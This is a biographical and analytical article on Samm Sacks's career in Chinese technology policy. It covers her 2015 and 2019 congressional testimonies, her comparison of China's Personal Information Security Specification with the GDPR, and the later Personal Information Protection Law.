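# Samm Sacks: career and main work on Chinese technology policy

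## Education, early work and the 2015 testimony for Eurasia Group

Samm Sacks is an American analyst of Chinese technology and data policy. She studies the laws and standards through which the Chinese government controls networks, data and foreign technology suppliers, and has spent much of her career explaining them to companies and to Congress. In 2026 she is a senior fellow at the Washington think tank New America. Sources from that year differ on her other affiliations. Sinica Podcast lists her under both New America and Yale Law School for a 2026 conference panel, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *From Funding to Foundries* lists her as a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center for a May 2026 panel. By July, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) was introducing her as a senior fellow at New America and a non-resident senior fellow at a Johns Hopkins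 University institute on America and China. It is unclear whether she still holds the Yale post at the end of the year.

Champions Speakers, an agency that books her for talks, gives the fullest list of years for her career. Because the list is marketing copy, the table below compares the agency's years with documents that show her in a post at a known date. These include a May 2019 biography from the U.S. House of Representatives and a Two Think Minimum interview, *Samm Sacks on the US-China Technology Relationship, Huawei, TikTok, and More* (2020), which names both New America and Yale.

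| Post | Year given by the agency | Dated document |
|---|---|---|
| Fulbright scholar, Beijing | 2004 | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, research associate | 2005 | – |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, fellow | 2008 | – |
| Defense Group Inc., analyst | – | – |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, associate | 2011 | – |
| Eurasia Group, China analyst | 2013 | June 2015 |
| Siemens, industrial cybersecurity | 2016 | – |
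| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), senior fellow | 2017 | 2018 |
| New America, fellow | 2018 | May 2019 |
| Yale Law School, Paul Tsai China Center, senior fellow | 2020 | June 2020 |
| Johns Hopkins University, non-resident senior fellow | – | July 2026 |

### Training and government work

Sacks came to technology policy through studying Chinese. She earned a bachelor's degree in Chinese literature at Brown University and a master's in international relations at Yale. In Beijing, she took Princeton's immersion course and did research as a Fulbright scholar. *Samm Sacks*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's short biography for her 2015 appearance, gives these details and also lists work in the Asia program of the Council on Foreign Relations and in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to the speaker agency, her job at the Council was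 to draft a task force report on US policy toward China and manage the research for it.

Biographies of Sacks describe her next work differently. The commission, the House and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), in *Samm Sacks*, say that she worked for two contractors, Booz Allen Hamilton and Defense Group Inc., and advised the US government on Chinese science and technology. The commission adds that she also advised Fortune 10 companies. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy documents, instead describes her as an "analyst and Chinese linguist with the intelligence community". ChinaFile's 2023 biography places that role "with the U.S. government", and the American Academy in Berlin's, from 2025, "with the U.S. national security community".

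Both versions may well describe the same jobs. Champions Speakers gives her title at Defense Group as linguist-analyst, and contractors of this kind do a lot of work for intelligence agencies. But no version names an agency that employed her. At the 2015 hearing, Commissioner Michael Wessel remarked that she had been in the government. She replied that she had been an analyst "just observing these trends from the outside" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Commercial Cyber Espionage and Barriers to Digital Trade in China*, 2015), which leaves it unclear whether she had worked for the government.

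Sacks next worked at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy that companies pay to tell them what governments are likely to do. She covered how China's political leadership affected industrial and technology policy, focusing on information technology, aerospace and pharmaceuticals. Her work there shaped her testimony, and several commissioners held the job against her.

### What Beijing was drafting

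A few terms recur throughout her work. Data localization is a legal requirement to store certain data in the country where a company collected it. A cross-border data flow is a transfer of data from one country to another, or access to the data from abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's lead agency for internet content, cybersecurity and data rules. The Cybersecurity Law, in effect since June 2017, is China's framework law on networks and data; later rules and standards add the details.

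Sacks testified in June 2015 before a body that Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. China had not yet published even a draft of its Cybersecurity Law, so she had to judge the overall significance of separate bills and directives, some of them only rumored. The timing made a calm discussion harder. Two weeks earlier, Americans had learned that hackers had stolen the personal records of four million current and former federal workers from the Office of Personnel Management, and suspicion had fallen on China.

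In *Regulatory Barriers to Digital Trade in China, and Costs to US Firms*, Sacks (2015) argued that Beijing would keep pushing for control over foreign technology, but that foreign firms would still have a place in the Chinese market. She traced the push to three motives. The government genuinely feared American equipment after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. President Xi Jinping wanted Chinese companies to move into more valuable products. The state also wanted to secure the large amount of data generated by the growth of online commerce while it consolidated power.

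American suppliers were most worried at the time about new rules requiring firms that sold information technology to Chinese banks to meet a standard officials called "secure and controllable". Commissioner Carte Goodwin, who co-chaired the hearing, described the proposals as forcing American companies and their customers to surrender source code and encryption software. Beijing had announced a temporary halt to the bank rules in April. Sacks expected them to return, though some in Washington took the halt for a retreat. She also noted that officials were pressing banks and state companies to buy from local suppliers regardless of the written policy.

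Sacks gave the draft counterterrorism law more weight because the top leadership was paying attention to it. It would have required telecom and internet companies to provide encryption keys for government surveillance and to keep their data on servers in China. American media had reported in March that Beijing had shelved the bill after President Obama complained to Xi. She called the reports unfounded and passed on rumors that officials were under pressure to speed up the bill.

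The breadth of the draft national security law worried Sacks. It asserted "sovereignty" in cyberspace, which she thought could eventually help break up the global internet. It also laid a basis for security reviews of foreign investment, which China was then testing only in its four free trade zones. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts similar reviews, but Sacks expected the Chinese reviewers to define security far more broadly, to include social stability, morals and ideology.

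### Why this time was different, and why firms would survive it

Sacks noted that the Chinese government had backed away from similar hardline policies before, including two from 2007 and 2010. In 2007 the Ministry of Public Security barred foreign companies from supplying core products to government, banks and other critical users. Under a 2010 certification scheme, the government demanded the intellectual property behind security products. In her view, the difference now was who was in charge. In February 2014 the Communist Party had set up a Central Leading Small Group for Network Security and Informatization, chaired by Xi. Its predecessor had been at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, under Premier Wen Jiabao. The new group had 22 members, about half of them at the most senior rank in the Party, the military or the government, and it could give orders across ministries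 that had long blocked one another.

She also saw the government putting more money into domestic industry than before. It had set up a 120 billion yuan fund for integrated circuits and promised over a trillion yuan for internet infrastructure over three years. The Made in China 2025 plan, then less than a month old, named ten sectors for support.

Even so, she gave several reasons to expect American companies to lose market share more slowly than many feared. Bank computer systems are intricate, and replacing their parts is expensive and risky. Chinese suppliers lagged behind foreign ones, especially in data security, and their customers knew this. Some Chinese companies had complained to regulators, and Eric Xu, then one of Huawei's rotating chief executives, had warned in April that hampering competition would stifle innovation. Three authorities were responsible for bank technology. The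 government also still wanted foreign expertise. It was relaxing ownership limits in online commerce and some telecom services, while raising the cost of operating in China through security reviews, local data centers and what she called "soft discrimination".

Sacks took the new policies so seriously because Xi's leading group was supposed to overcome the fragmentation of the Chinese bureaucracy. A few pages later, she cited that fragmentation as a reason officials would struggle to carry the policies out. Both can be true if the center can pass laws but is too weak to enforce them at each bank, though she did not explain this.

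Commissioner Katherine Tobin responded to Sacks's optimism by pointing out that the number of Cisco products on the Chinese government's approved purchasing list had fallen from 60 in 2012 to zero in 2014. Sacks answered that government and banks would be the hardest customers to keep, but that private companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, were a different market. She said a firm like Cisco should turn to them and choose its Chinese partners carefully.

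### The advice to keep the laws vague

Because she expected the laws to pass, her main recommendation was that American officials stop trying to block them and work instead to keep the wording "broad and discretionary". Under a vague clause, a company can negotiate with the ministry or offer a cheaper measure that meets the purpose, whereas a precise order to hand over its keys forces it to obey or leave. She told Wessel that the worst outcome would be a counterterrorism law so narrowly drawn that American firms had no room to maneuver, and she feared that public pressure would produce one.

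Officials decide how to apply a vague clause, so a ministry can read it generously one year and harshly the next, and a foreign company has little recourse. Sacks knew this, and when Goodwin asked her to compare the two bills with American practice, she criticized the national security law for its broad language. In the same answer, she welcomed broad language in the counterterrorism law. The distinction is defensible, because a company has some room in how it complies with vague duties, while a vague power to block investments benefits only the state. In practice, though, a single law tends to contain both kinds of vagueness.

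Matthew Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the other witness on the panel, started from nearly the opposite premise. He testified about China's blocking and filtering of American internet services, and much of his complaint was that the criteria were unpublished and arbitrary. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to publish their regulations and apply them evenly, so he wanted the United States to bring a case. The commissioners were skeptical. William Reinsch, the chairman, asked what the country would get if it won, and Jeffrey Fiedler answered, "Nothing." Schruers pointed out that a winner can get permission to retaliate in a sector of its choosing, but Fiedler thought the market would be gone by then.

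Fiedler also challenged Sacks, who had advised American officials to explain to Beijing that localization would expose Chinese networks to attack and burden Chinese start-ups. He objected that this treated the Chinese leaders "as if they're stupid", and the commission's vice chairman, Dennis Shea, agreed that they knew their own interests. The objection is fair. Sacks could point to Chinese companies that made the same case at home, but she had also testified that the hardliners had sidelined those companies. She did not explain why Xi's government should listen to the argument from Washington after ignoring it from its own companies.

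Both men then pressed her on "leverage", a word she had used in her written testimony, giving Chinese companies' access to American markets as an example. Fiedler wanted retaliatory measures, but Sacks would not name any. She pointed instead to reciprocity, saying that Beijing was opening some sectors partly because it wanted its own companies to be welcome abroad. When Shea asked her to go further, she said she was not a policy advocate, although her testimony included a page of policy recommendations.

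Wessel raised a more serious objection. He summed up her message as "get over it" (she declined the phrase) and granted that it was sound advice for a business, but he thought it was dangerous for a country. He argued that each joint venture and disclosure of code would tie American companies more closely to China, until they had too much at stake to let their government push back. Wessel objected again after Sacks told another commissioner that she advised clients to align their strategy with the priorities of the Chinese government and the Party. He said that businesses had promised Congress that engagement would change China when they sought permanent normal trade relations with the country, and that they were now adapting to the Party instead.

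She replied that she meant priorities such as jobs, energy efficiency and broadband for remote regions, and that her work did not involve censorship. That is a reasonable description of her practice, but it does not resolve Wessel's worry about dependence. Her exchange with Reinsch did not resolve it either. In it, she agreed that companies often underestimate the risk to their intellectual property in joint research, which her written testimony had listed among the new opportunities for American firms.

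### How the forecasts turned out

Sacks was right about the direction of Chinese law but less accurate about its timing. She expected the national security law to pass the following year, but the legislature adopted it on July 1, 2015, sixteen days after she spoke. The law included both of the provisions that had worried her, one on sovereignty in cyberspace and the other on a national security review that covers foreign investment.

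Her forecast for the counterterrorism law was more accurate. Her written text said it would pass within the coming year, her spoken statement said "this year", and it passed in December 2015. She also said Beijing might soften the clauses on encryption and local storage and use broader language instead, which is roughly what happened. The final law dropped the requirements that companies keep data on Chinese servers and hand over their encryption in advance. It still required them to give the police and state security organs technical interfaces, decryption and other help in terrorism investigations. Companies could live with that more easily than with the draft, but it let the authorities decide how much help to ask for, so the result could be cited both for and against her advice on vague wording.

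Sacks's testimony was weakest on the bank rules. She thought regulators were likely to revisit them, but the suspended rules did not return in their original form. Foreign governments and companies had lobbied hard against the rules, so this outcome fits poorly with her view that Beijing had become less receptive to American pressure. The idea behind the rules survived in measures the CAC issued in 2017 for reviewing the security of network products, with the stated purpose of making them more "secure and controllable". Sacks had included a review body of this kind on her list in 2015.

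Similarly, lawmakers removed a data localization requirement from the counterterrorism law but included one in the Cybersecurity Law, which they passed in November 2016. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China. Sacks had warned that softer wording in one bill would not by itself reduce the risk to foreign firms, given the leadership's goals. That warning has held up better than anything else she told the commission. Her forecast on market share is harder to assess because she gave no figure or date.

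After leaving Eurasia Group, Sacks joined Siemens, the German engineering company, where she launched the industrial cybersecurity business in Asia and focused on the energy sector in Japan, South Korea and China. For about a year, her work included selling foreign security technology in China, whose market barriers she had described to the commission. FPRI places the job between Eurasia Group and CSIS, and the speaker agency dates it to 2016.

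## CSIS and the comparison of China's privacy standard with European law

Sacks moved from Siemens to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as a senior fellow in its Technology Policy Program. She led its "China Cyber Outlook" project, which, according to FPRI, covered data flows and privacy, the political leadership of China's technology sector, the growing body of Chinese standards, and the expansion of Chinese technology companies abroad. The Cybersecurity Law had left many of its main terms undefined, and much of her work at CSIS was finding out what companies would have to do.

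### Six systems and how they interlock

In late 2017 Sacks wrote a guide to the law with Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group, her former employer, Graham Webster of Yale Law School and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University. All three also had posts at New America, which she would join later. In *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On* (2017), they sorted the laws, plans and draft rules into six systems:

- Internet content: controls on what people publish online, including real-name registration and a duty on platforms to police their users.
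- Multi-level protection: a ranking of networks by sensitivity, which the Ministry of Public Security had run since 2006.
- Critical information infrastructure: extra duties for operators in sectors such as power, water and finance.
- Personal information and important data: rules on consent, on storage inside China and on checks before data leaves the country.
- Network products and services: security reviews of the equipment and software that critical infrastructure operators use.
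- Incident management: emergency plans and the reporting of cyberattacks.

Triolo and colleagues called China's cybersecurity systems an "interlocking matrix" because a definition in one system could trigger duties in several others. For example, draft regulations from July 2017 counted cloud computing as critical infrastructure. If that definition held, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would review the products a cloud provider used, and the Ministry of Public Security would still rank its network. The provider would also have to keep certain data in China and report attacks to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Nobody had worked out how these reviews fitted together. Triolo and colleagues thought the unsettled division of authority between the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security was probably delaying the new product reviews.

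Lawmakers had kept the law broad to accommodate these competing agencies, leaving the details to a standards committee, TC260. Its members include experts from Chinese and foreign companies. Sacks had a public exchange about one of the committee's standards, on personal data, with the man who had led its drafting.

### The claim that China had gone further than Europe

The Personal Information Security Specification is a Chinese national standard on how organizations should collect, store, use and share personal data. It took effect on May 1, 2018, the same month the European Union began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The standard is not legally binding, but Chinese regulators refer to standards like it when they review companies, so Sacks expected companies to comply.

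In *New China Data Privacy Standard Looks More Far-Reaching than GDPR* (2018), a short CSIS commentary, she wrote that its requirements were "more onerous" than even Europe's. She gave four reasons:

- The GDPR gives extra protection to specific types of data. The Specification gives it to any personal data that could harm someone's safety, property, reputation or health if a company lost or abused it.
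- The GDPR does not always require consent, because a company can rely on its own "legitimate interests". Sacks found no such ground in the Specification.
- The Specification demanded more of privacy notices, which companies had to present to users "one by one". The GDPR lets a company leave out information that a person already has.
- The Specification set more detailed requirements for security testing and procedures. Chinese data rules as a whole also dealt with national security, which the GDPR does not.

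The point about notices was weaker than it looked, because in DigiChina's 2019 translation the clause on delivering a privacy policy to each person allows a public announcement where individual delivery would be too expensive or difficult. The point about how broadly the Specification defines sensitive data was much stronger, since its examples include location and transaction records, which most apps collect.

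Sacks offered the comparison only as a first look and warned that a single standard was not equivalent to a law that had gone through a long legislative process. Her larger concern was the United States, regardless of whether the Chinese or European rules were stricter. She argued that China and the European Union were both building comprehensive data rules, while American companies had no national privacy law and could only react to what others decided.

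### The drafter's reply

Hong Yanqing, the lead drafter, answered her in Chinese. According to a biography from the International Telecommunication Union, he is a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology with a law doctorate from Utrecht, so he was well placed to compare the two systems. Sacks quoted his reply in English in a follow-up, *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR* (2018), for which she also consulted lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb. After exchanges with Hong and others involved, she concluded that the drafters had used the GDPR as their main model but deliberately made their standard more permissive for business, partly because the government did not want to deprive Chinese AI developers of large datasets.

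The legal argument began with the meaning of consent. Under the GDPR, consent requires an action, such as ticking a box, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The Specification defines "explicit consent" in much the same way, but requires it only in certain cases, such as for sensitive information (section 5.5). The general rule, in section 5.3, requires only "authorized consent". An earlier draft had required explicit consent throughout, but the drafters removed the word "explicit" from some sections. Sacks inferred that ordinary consent could be something less. Hong told her that it could be "implied or silent" in certain instances, which he considered closer to American practice, but conceded that the text never uses the word "implied".

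Sacks simplified European law when she wrote that the GDPR recognizes only explicit consent. Li and Chen (2024), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, note that the GDPR also requires "explicit" consent when a company relies on consent to use sensitive data. Her contrast still holds, because even ordinary consent in Europe requires an affirmative act.

The Chinese standard also lacks "legitimate interests", the most flexible of the GDPR's five alternatives to consent as a ground for processing personal data. This ground lets a company use data for its own purposes without asking, unless the person's rights outweigh those purposes. The drafters discussed adding it in several rounds of talks with companies. But Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to obtain consent and offers no alternative, and a standards committee cannot add a ground that the legislature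 left out. Hong wrote, "We are not legislators," and compared the work to "dancing with shackles".

The drafters therefore kept consent as the rule and widened the exemptions from it. Section 5.4 lists eleven situations in which a company needs no consent. The drafters added three of these in later versions, giving companies more room than the law did. Exemption (f) covers data from legitimate public sources such as news reports. Exemption (g) covers data a company needs to sign or perform a contract at the person's request. Exemption (h) covers data it needs to keep a product safe and stable, for example to find and fix faults.

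The GDPR also has a contract ground, but Sacks understood this ground to be narrow under European law, whereas exemption (g) might also cover signing up for a service or completing an application. She saw no real European equivalent to exemption (h), which overstates the difference, since recital 49 of the GDPR lists network security as a legitimate interest. In practice, a European company has to weigh that interest against the user's rights, while a Chinese company only has to show that the processing is necessary.

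Hong went further and argued that consent was easier for companies, because those relying on legitimate interests in Europe must justify that decision and may get it wrong. European lawyers told Sacks that consent was the harder option, since a company must prove that people were properly informed, and people can later withdraw their consent. Sacks found Hong's argument reasonable because consent in China might be implied. His argument is weaker on withdrawal, because the Specification also lets people withdraw consent.

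### Signing up for an app

Suppose someone signs up for a food delivery app after reading its privacy policy. The table shows how the company could justify four uses of that person's data under Hong's reading of the Specification.

| What the company does | GDPR | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the name and street address the user entered, to deliver meals | Contract; no consent needed | Exemption (g); no consent needed |
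| Uses technical records to fix a fault in the app | Legitimate interests, weighed against the user's rights | Exemption (h); no weighing |
| Uses the street address to choose advertisements | Consent by an affirmative act, or legitimate interests | Consent, possibly implied |
| Tracks the phone's location to suggest restaurants, as an optional extra | Consent by an affirmative act, or legitimate interests | Explicit consent; a user who refuses can still order meals |

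China's standard and European law treat the delivery and the repair almost alike, though the Chinese company has less to justify. Implied consent would matter for the advertising, because a Chinese company could perhaps treat continued use of the app as agreement. The gap is still small in practice, because tapping "sign up" counts as explicit consent under the Specification, so a company that explained the advertising beforehand might already have all the consent it needed.

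The Specification is stricter than the GDPR on location data, because it treats this data as sensitive and the GDPR generally does not. Sacks had made this point about sensitive data in her first article. She did not return to it in the follow-up, or revisit privacy notices or security testing. Her revised judgment is convincing on consent, the only issue she and Hong had argued about, but it does not show that the Specification as a whole was looser than the GDPR.

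The rule on optional extras was also hard to apply. In *What the Facebook Scandal Means in a Land without Facebook*, a CSIS commentary from April 2018, Sacks, Lu Xiaomeng and Li Manyi noted that the drafters had not defined which functions were "core" and which were "additional". Che Ning of the Agricultural Bank of China had complained that the two were becoming harder to tell apart in banking. Mobile payments, for instance, had gone from an extra to a core service within a couple of years.

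At least one news report still repeated the original claim. TechCentral.ie's *China's GDPR-inspired data privacy law is now in effect* (2018), published on June 18, stated that the standard "goes even further" than the GDPR and attributed this to Sacks, who had just spoken at a conference in London. She does not say this in any of her quoted remarks. She told the audience that Hong had modeled the standard on the GDPR and wanted to give users more control. When she called China "further ahead" than anywhere else, she was talking about its regulation of cyberspace as a whole, including censorship and critical infrastructure. The report also called the standard a law.

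Meanwhile, lawyers were giving companies advice that applied regardless of which regime was stricter. In the title of *Busting the Myth* (2018), McGinty, Parsons and colleagues warned that complying with the GDPR did not give companies a "free pass" in China.

### Who would enforce it

Sacks accepted Hong's account of what the drafters intended, but other officials would apply the text, and she expected selective enforcement. An official who wanted to punish a company for relying on implied consent could point out that the Specification never mentions it. Relying on the exemptions was even riskier, because the Cybersecurity Law does not provide for collection without consent and a nonbinding standard cannot override a law. A company using exemption (g) therefore depended on officials choosing not to object.

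Sacks also could not tell how a company would claim an exemption. A European company decides for itself which legal ground applies and risks a heavy fine if it is wrong. She thought a company in China might face an audit or have to seek approval, probably through an opaque process. Whom it would ask was unclear, because China had no data protection authority and several ministries were competing for the role.

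In early cases under the Cybersecurity Law, some of those authorities had penalized one company for failing to keep access logs and another for serving people who had not given their real identities. The delivery company in the example could thus be penalized for collecting too much data or too little. In their April commentary, Sacks, Lu and Li argued that China was restraining companies' use of personal data while expanding the government's own access to it. They suggested "data protection" as a more accurate term than "data privacy" for what Beijing was building.

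Sacks's doubts about divided authority soon looked justified when the Ministry of Public Security released its own draft guidelines on personal information on November 30, 2018. In *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules*, Sacks, Shi and Triolo (2018) described the draft as the ministry's first major move into data governance, though, as the title indicates, they saw it as consistent with the existing rules.

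The Specification's drafters had decided that it let companies collect too much data. In January 2019 TC260 published a proposed revision that would ban companies from bundling services to coerce users into sharing data, and would change the exemptions from consent. A revised version took effect in 2020. The drafters' quick move to close loopholes supports Sacks's second reading of the original text over her first.

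### The privacy law of 2021

The exchange with Hong was about a standard, but Sacks wrote that a full privacy law would be a better comparison with the GDPR. Her forecasts of when China would have one changed quickly. In her first article, she thought a law was likely in 2018. She had some reason to think so, since the legislature had called for one in December, and Li and Chen describe a 2017 bill led by a member of the legislature. But Chinese scholars had been drafting such bills since 2005 without result. In the follow-up, Sacks estimated that the law was two to five years from completion, and in April she and her co-authors expected it to take several years, if it came into effect at all.

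The legislature published a first draft in October 2020 and passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) in August 2021. It took effect on November 1 of that year. The first forecast was off by three years, and the second was correct, though its range of two to five years was wide.

Li and Chen find too many similarities between the PIPL and the GDPR to be a coincidence. Both laws apply to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people inside the territory or analyze their behavior. They share key definitions and give people the right to see, correct, delete and move their data. The main differences are in enforcement and cross-border transfers. The GDPR requires independent regulators, whereas the PIPL puts the CAC in charge, alongside other government departments. A European company can sometimes send data abroad based on a person's consent alone. In China, a company also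 needs a CAC security assessment, certification, a standard contract or another officially approved route.

Li and Chen call such borrowing "gravity assist", after the way a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity to pick up speed and change course. They argue that Chinese lawmakers used the GDPR as a ready-made template to pass a law quickly, while pursuing their own goal of state control over cyberspace. Sacks had reported something similar about the Specification, whose drafters also took the European model and changed what did not suit them. Li and Chen doubt that the usual explanation, the "Brussels Effect", explains much here. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses that term for the European Union's power to spread its rules through the size of its market and the prestige of its laws. China sells few digital services to Europe, and its state surveillance rules out the formal European recognition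 that would let personal data flow freely to China. Li and Chen acknowledge that little of the legislative record is public, so their account of the lawmakers' motives is partly inference.

The PIPL also casts doubt on part of Hong's explanation. He had blamed the Cybersecurity Law for the absence of legitimate interests as a ground for processing data, but the legislature was free to add that ground in 2021 and did not. Article 13 of the PIPL permits processing that is necessary for a contract, much like exemption (g), but contains no general ground of legitimate interests. Lee (2021), in *Personal Data, Global Effects*, found that the 2020 draft relied on consent even more than the GDPR and often required "separate consent", for instance before a company passed data to a third party. The friendlier treatment that Hong described had come from a committee that consulted closely with companies.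 On consent, the PIPL was closer to Sacks's first description of the Specification than to her second.

Her predictions about how the rules would work in practice have proved more accurate. Lee confirms that the Specification, though nonbinding, became the main reference for regulators until the PIPL. Li and Chen report that the CAC has since issued little guidance on people's rights under the PIPL, leaving courts to interpret vague provisions case by case. Sacks stressed the burden on companies once the law was in force. She told Axios for *China's new privacy law leaves U.S. behind* that those handling Chinese users' data were reassessing their exposure and "asking is it worth it or not".

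### Other work from the CSIS years

Sacks's largest project on standards at CSIS was *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business in China* (2018), a report she wrote with Manyi Kathy Li. They counted nearly 300 new national cybersecurity standards and grouped them into eight schemes. Most of the standards were officially "recommended", but a supplier might lose a sale without the matching certificate, and state buyers could write a standard into their purchasing requirements. Sacks and Li also warned that Beijing could use the standards to retaliate in a trade war, by delaying licenses or shutting down a successful American company, and that the damage could outlast any settlement on tariffs.

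Sacks advised American officials to keep Chinese laws vague. Three years later, she and Li wrote that vague wording gave Beijing a way to avoid trade complaints and impose burdensome rules when it chose.

Sacks also wrote for a wider audience, publishing "Beijing Wants to Rewrite the Rules of the Internet" in The Atlantic on June 18, 2018. In her London talk, she had previewed an argument that China appealed to other governments as a model, citing Vietnam's new cybersecurity law and Tanzania's work with Chinese officials, though she did not think Beijing had a master plan to export its system. In October, she and Lorand Laskai published "The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage" in Foreign Affairs. She drew on that article in her testimony to a Senate subcommittee the following March, *China Challenges to U.S. Commerce* (Sacks, 2019).

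## New America, DigiChina and the 2019 testimony to Congress

Sacks moved from CSIS to New America between October 2018, when Foreign Affairs still listed her at CSIS, and March 6, 2019, when she recorded Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks on the U.S.-China tech relationship* as Cybersecurity Policy and China Digital Economy Fellow. According to her U.S. House of Representatives biography, she led the DigiChina Data Governance Project, which tracked Chinese rules on privacy, security and cross-border data transfers and compared them with those of Europe, the United States and other Asian countries. She also ran a roundtable on technology policy in New York. Asia Experts Forum's *Samm Sacks on Why Chinese Tech Companies Perform Poorly Abroad* lists another project, Data & Great Power Competition, on how geopolitics affects the rules for who benefits from data. By June 2020 she was writing a book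 with the same title.

Graham Webster, one of Sacks's co-authors on the 2017 guide to the Cybersecurity Law, is DigiChina's editor in chief. Some of the translations in its archive come from China Copyright and Media, a website where Rogier Creemers, another of the guide's co-authors, had posted his own translations. DigiChina is now at Stanford. It lists Sacks as a senior editor and tags its older items "Originally published at New America".

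Sacks relied on this work when she testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on May 8, 2019. In her written statement, she cited a DigiChina article she had written with Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania for the claim that Beijing wanted China to become a "cyber superpower". She cited another, by Triolo, Webster and two colleagues, for Beijing's plan to depend less on foreign suppliers of "core technologies".

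### A small yard and a high fence

The committee was holding five hearings on China that week, and trade negotiators were due to meet the next day under the threat of new American tariffs. Sacks told the members that a trade deal would not end the conflict over technology. She proposed a "small yard, high fence" policy, meaning that the United States should protect only a few technologies, but aggressively.

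She credited the phrase to Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, as she and Lorand Laskai had done in their Foreign Affairs article of October 2018. In Al Majalla's reprint of *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, Laskai and Sacks argue that the Trump administration was aiming for "decoupling", or separating the American and Chinese technology sectors. They thought this might have worked against the Soviet Union, when government-funded laboratories in each country did most of the research. By 2018, companies and investors were doing research across borders. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel earned large profits in China and spent much of them on research, so cutting off their Chinese sales would also cut their research budgets.

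Laskai and Sacks supported stricter screening of Chinese investment, provided officials looked at who owned a company, who ran it and whether it had large military contracts. They gave little weight to a Communist Party office inside a company or an honorary title from a ministry, because Chinese companies needed such things to survive.

In her House testimony, Sacks applied the same idea to export controls. The Commerce Department had asked industry to comment on a list of "emerging technologies" that it might restrict, and she found the list too vague. She proposed restricting a technology only if it met three conditions:

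- It is essential to military technology. Being useful to the military is not enough, since armed forces buy many ordinary commercial products.
- Few people understand it, and they work in the United States or like-minded countries.
- Only the United States, or countries with similar export controls, develop it.

The last condition is meant to protect American suppliers. If a foreign company can sell a similar part without a license, manufacturers will redesign their products to avoid the American one. The American supplier then loses the sale, and China gets the technology anyway.

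Sacks wanted military and civilian experts to review the list regularly, because she thought nobody could know in advance which technologies would matter most to national security. This uncertainty is a good reason for regular reviews, but officials could also cite it as a reason to restrict too much rather than too little until they know more. She did not answer that argument and warned only that broad controls would harm American companies, and with them the defense industry.

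### What export controls could not reach

Facial recognition would fail at least two of her conditions, since researchers published much of the code and Chinese companies were building their own systems. Yet it was one of the technologies that worried her most, because the Chinese government was using it in Xinjiang, along with biometric scans and devices that searched phones, to monitor and detain Uighurs and other Muslims.

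Sacks therefore recommended developing ethical standards for joint AI research with international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Before starting a project with a Chinese partner, a company or university would consider how close the work was to practical use, how widely the technology had already spread and whether the Chinese government might take it over. Outside auditors might check the answers. She admitted that the solution was incomplete, but thought that if the United States ended all joint research, it would lose access to Chinese talent and knowledge of what Chinese laboratories were doing.

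The proposal's main weakness is enforcement. ISO standards are voluntary, and China belongs to the organization. Within a year, Sacks wrote that existing voluntary guidelines were "not up to the task" and that companies also needed legislation.

Finally, she recommended that the United States invest more in research, infrastructure and science education. She cited three University of Pennsylvania scholars who wanted to double research funding in fields such as AI, 5G mobile networks and quantum computing.

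### The other witnesses and the committee's questions

Two of the other witnesses, Elizabeth Economy of the Council on Foreign Relations and Kelly Magsamen of the Center for American Progress, agreed with Sacks that the United States was too defensive. Both put more weight on other countries than she did. Economy wanted Washington to offer developing countries an alternative to Chinese infrastructure loans, such as a program for sustainable cities. She also favored reciprocity, for example by using access for Chinese media and scholars as leverage to win the same access for Americans. Magsamen wanted closer digital trade with Europe and a rule that Chinese companies disclose their owners before entering the American market.

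Aaron Friedberg of Princeton disagreed with Sacks more deeply. He thought China's own policies had already started some decoupling in high technology and that Washington only had to decide how far and how fast to go. Sacks told the committee that the two countries' dependence on each other was "not going away". When Representative John Curtis asked whether China was an enemy, an adversary or a competitor, she said that "interconnected" should come before whichever word he chose. Friedberg chose "adversary", and Economy leaned toward the same word.

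Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that collaboration made sense with a country that "likes to steal things", and asked whether American companies could compete in 5G. Sacks replied that the United States had "no viable alternative" to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and that it was too late to create one, according to the transcript in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Smart Competition* (2019). She used this to argue for staying in the Chinese market, whose profits would help pay for the next generation of technology. She later mentioned two "struggling" European suppliers, so countries that wanted to avoid Huawei had other options, but no American ones.

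Albio Sires, a New Jersey Democrat, described visiting a quantum research group at an institute in his district. Nine of the group's ten students were Chinese. Sacks recommended more research funding, better reasons for Chinese scientists to stay and investment in science education. When Sires asked how to recruit Americans, she replied, "That is probably a good idea." Magsamen proposed tuition assistance for American graduate students.

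Representative Steve Watkins asked whether the Chinese government or private actors were responsible for stealing intellectual property. Sacks pointed to China's more than 300 cybersecurity standards, which she said could force companies to reveal source code. She called this a channel for theft that had "nothing to do with State actors", which was confusing because state bodies issue the standards. But her underlying point was useful to members who hoped for a trade deal. China could promise to stop demanding technology from foreign partners in joint ventures and still obtain it through security reviews.

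She was more willing to support restrictions over Xinjiang. Tom Malinowski, a Democrat who had been the State Department's senior human rights official, asked whether Congress should make companies disclose their ties to Chinese security services, or discourage business with companies involved in repression. "Absolutely," Sacks said, but she warned that such a law would be hard to apply because many leading Chinese AI start-ups worked both with surveillance firms and on harmless projects, such as growing cucumbers. Malinowski asked all four witnesses for specific proposals.

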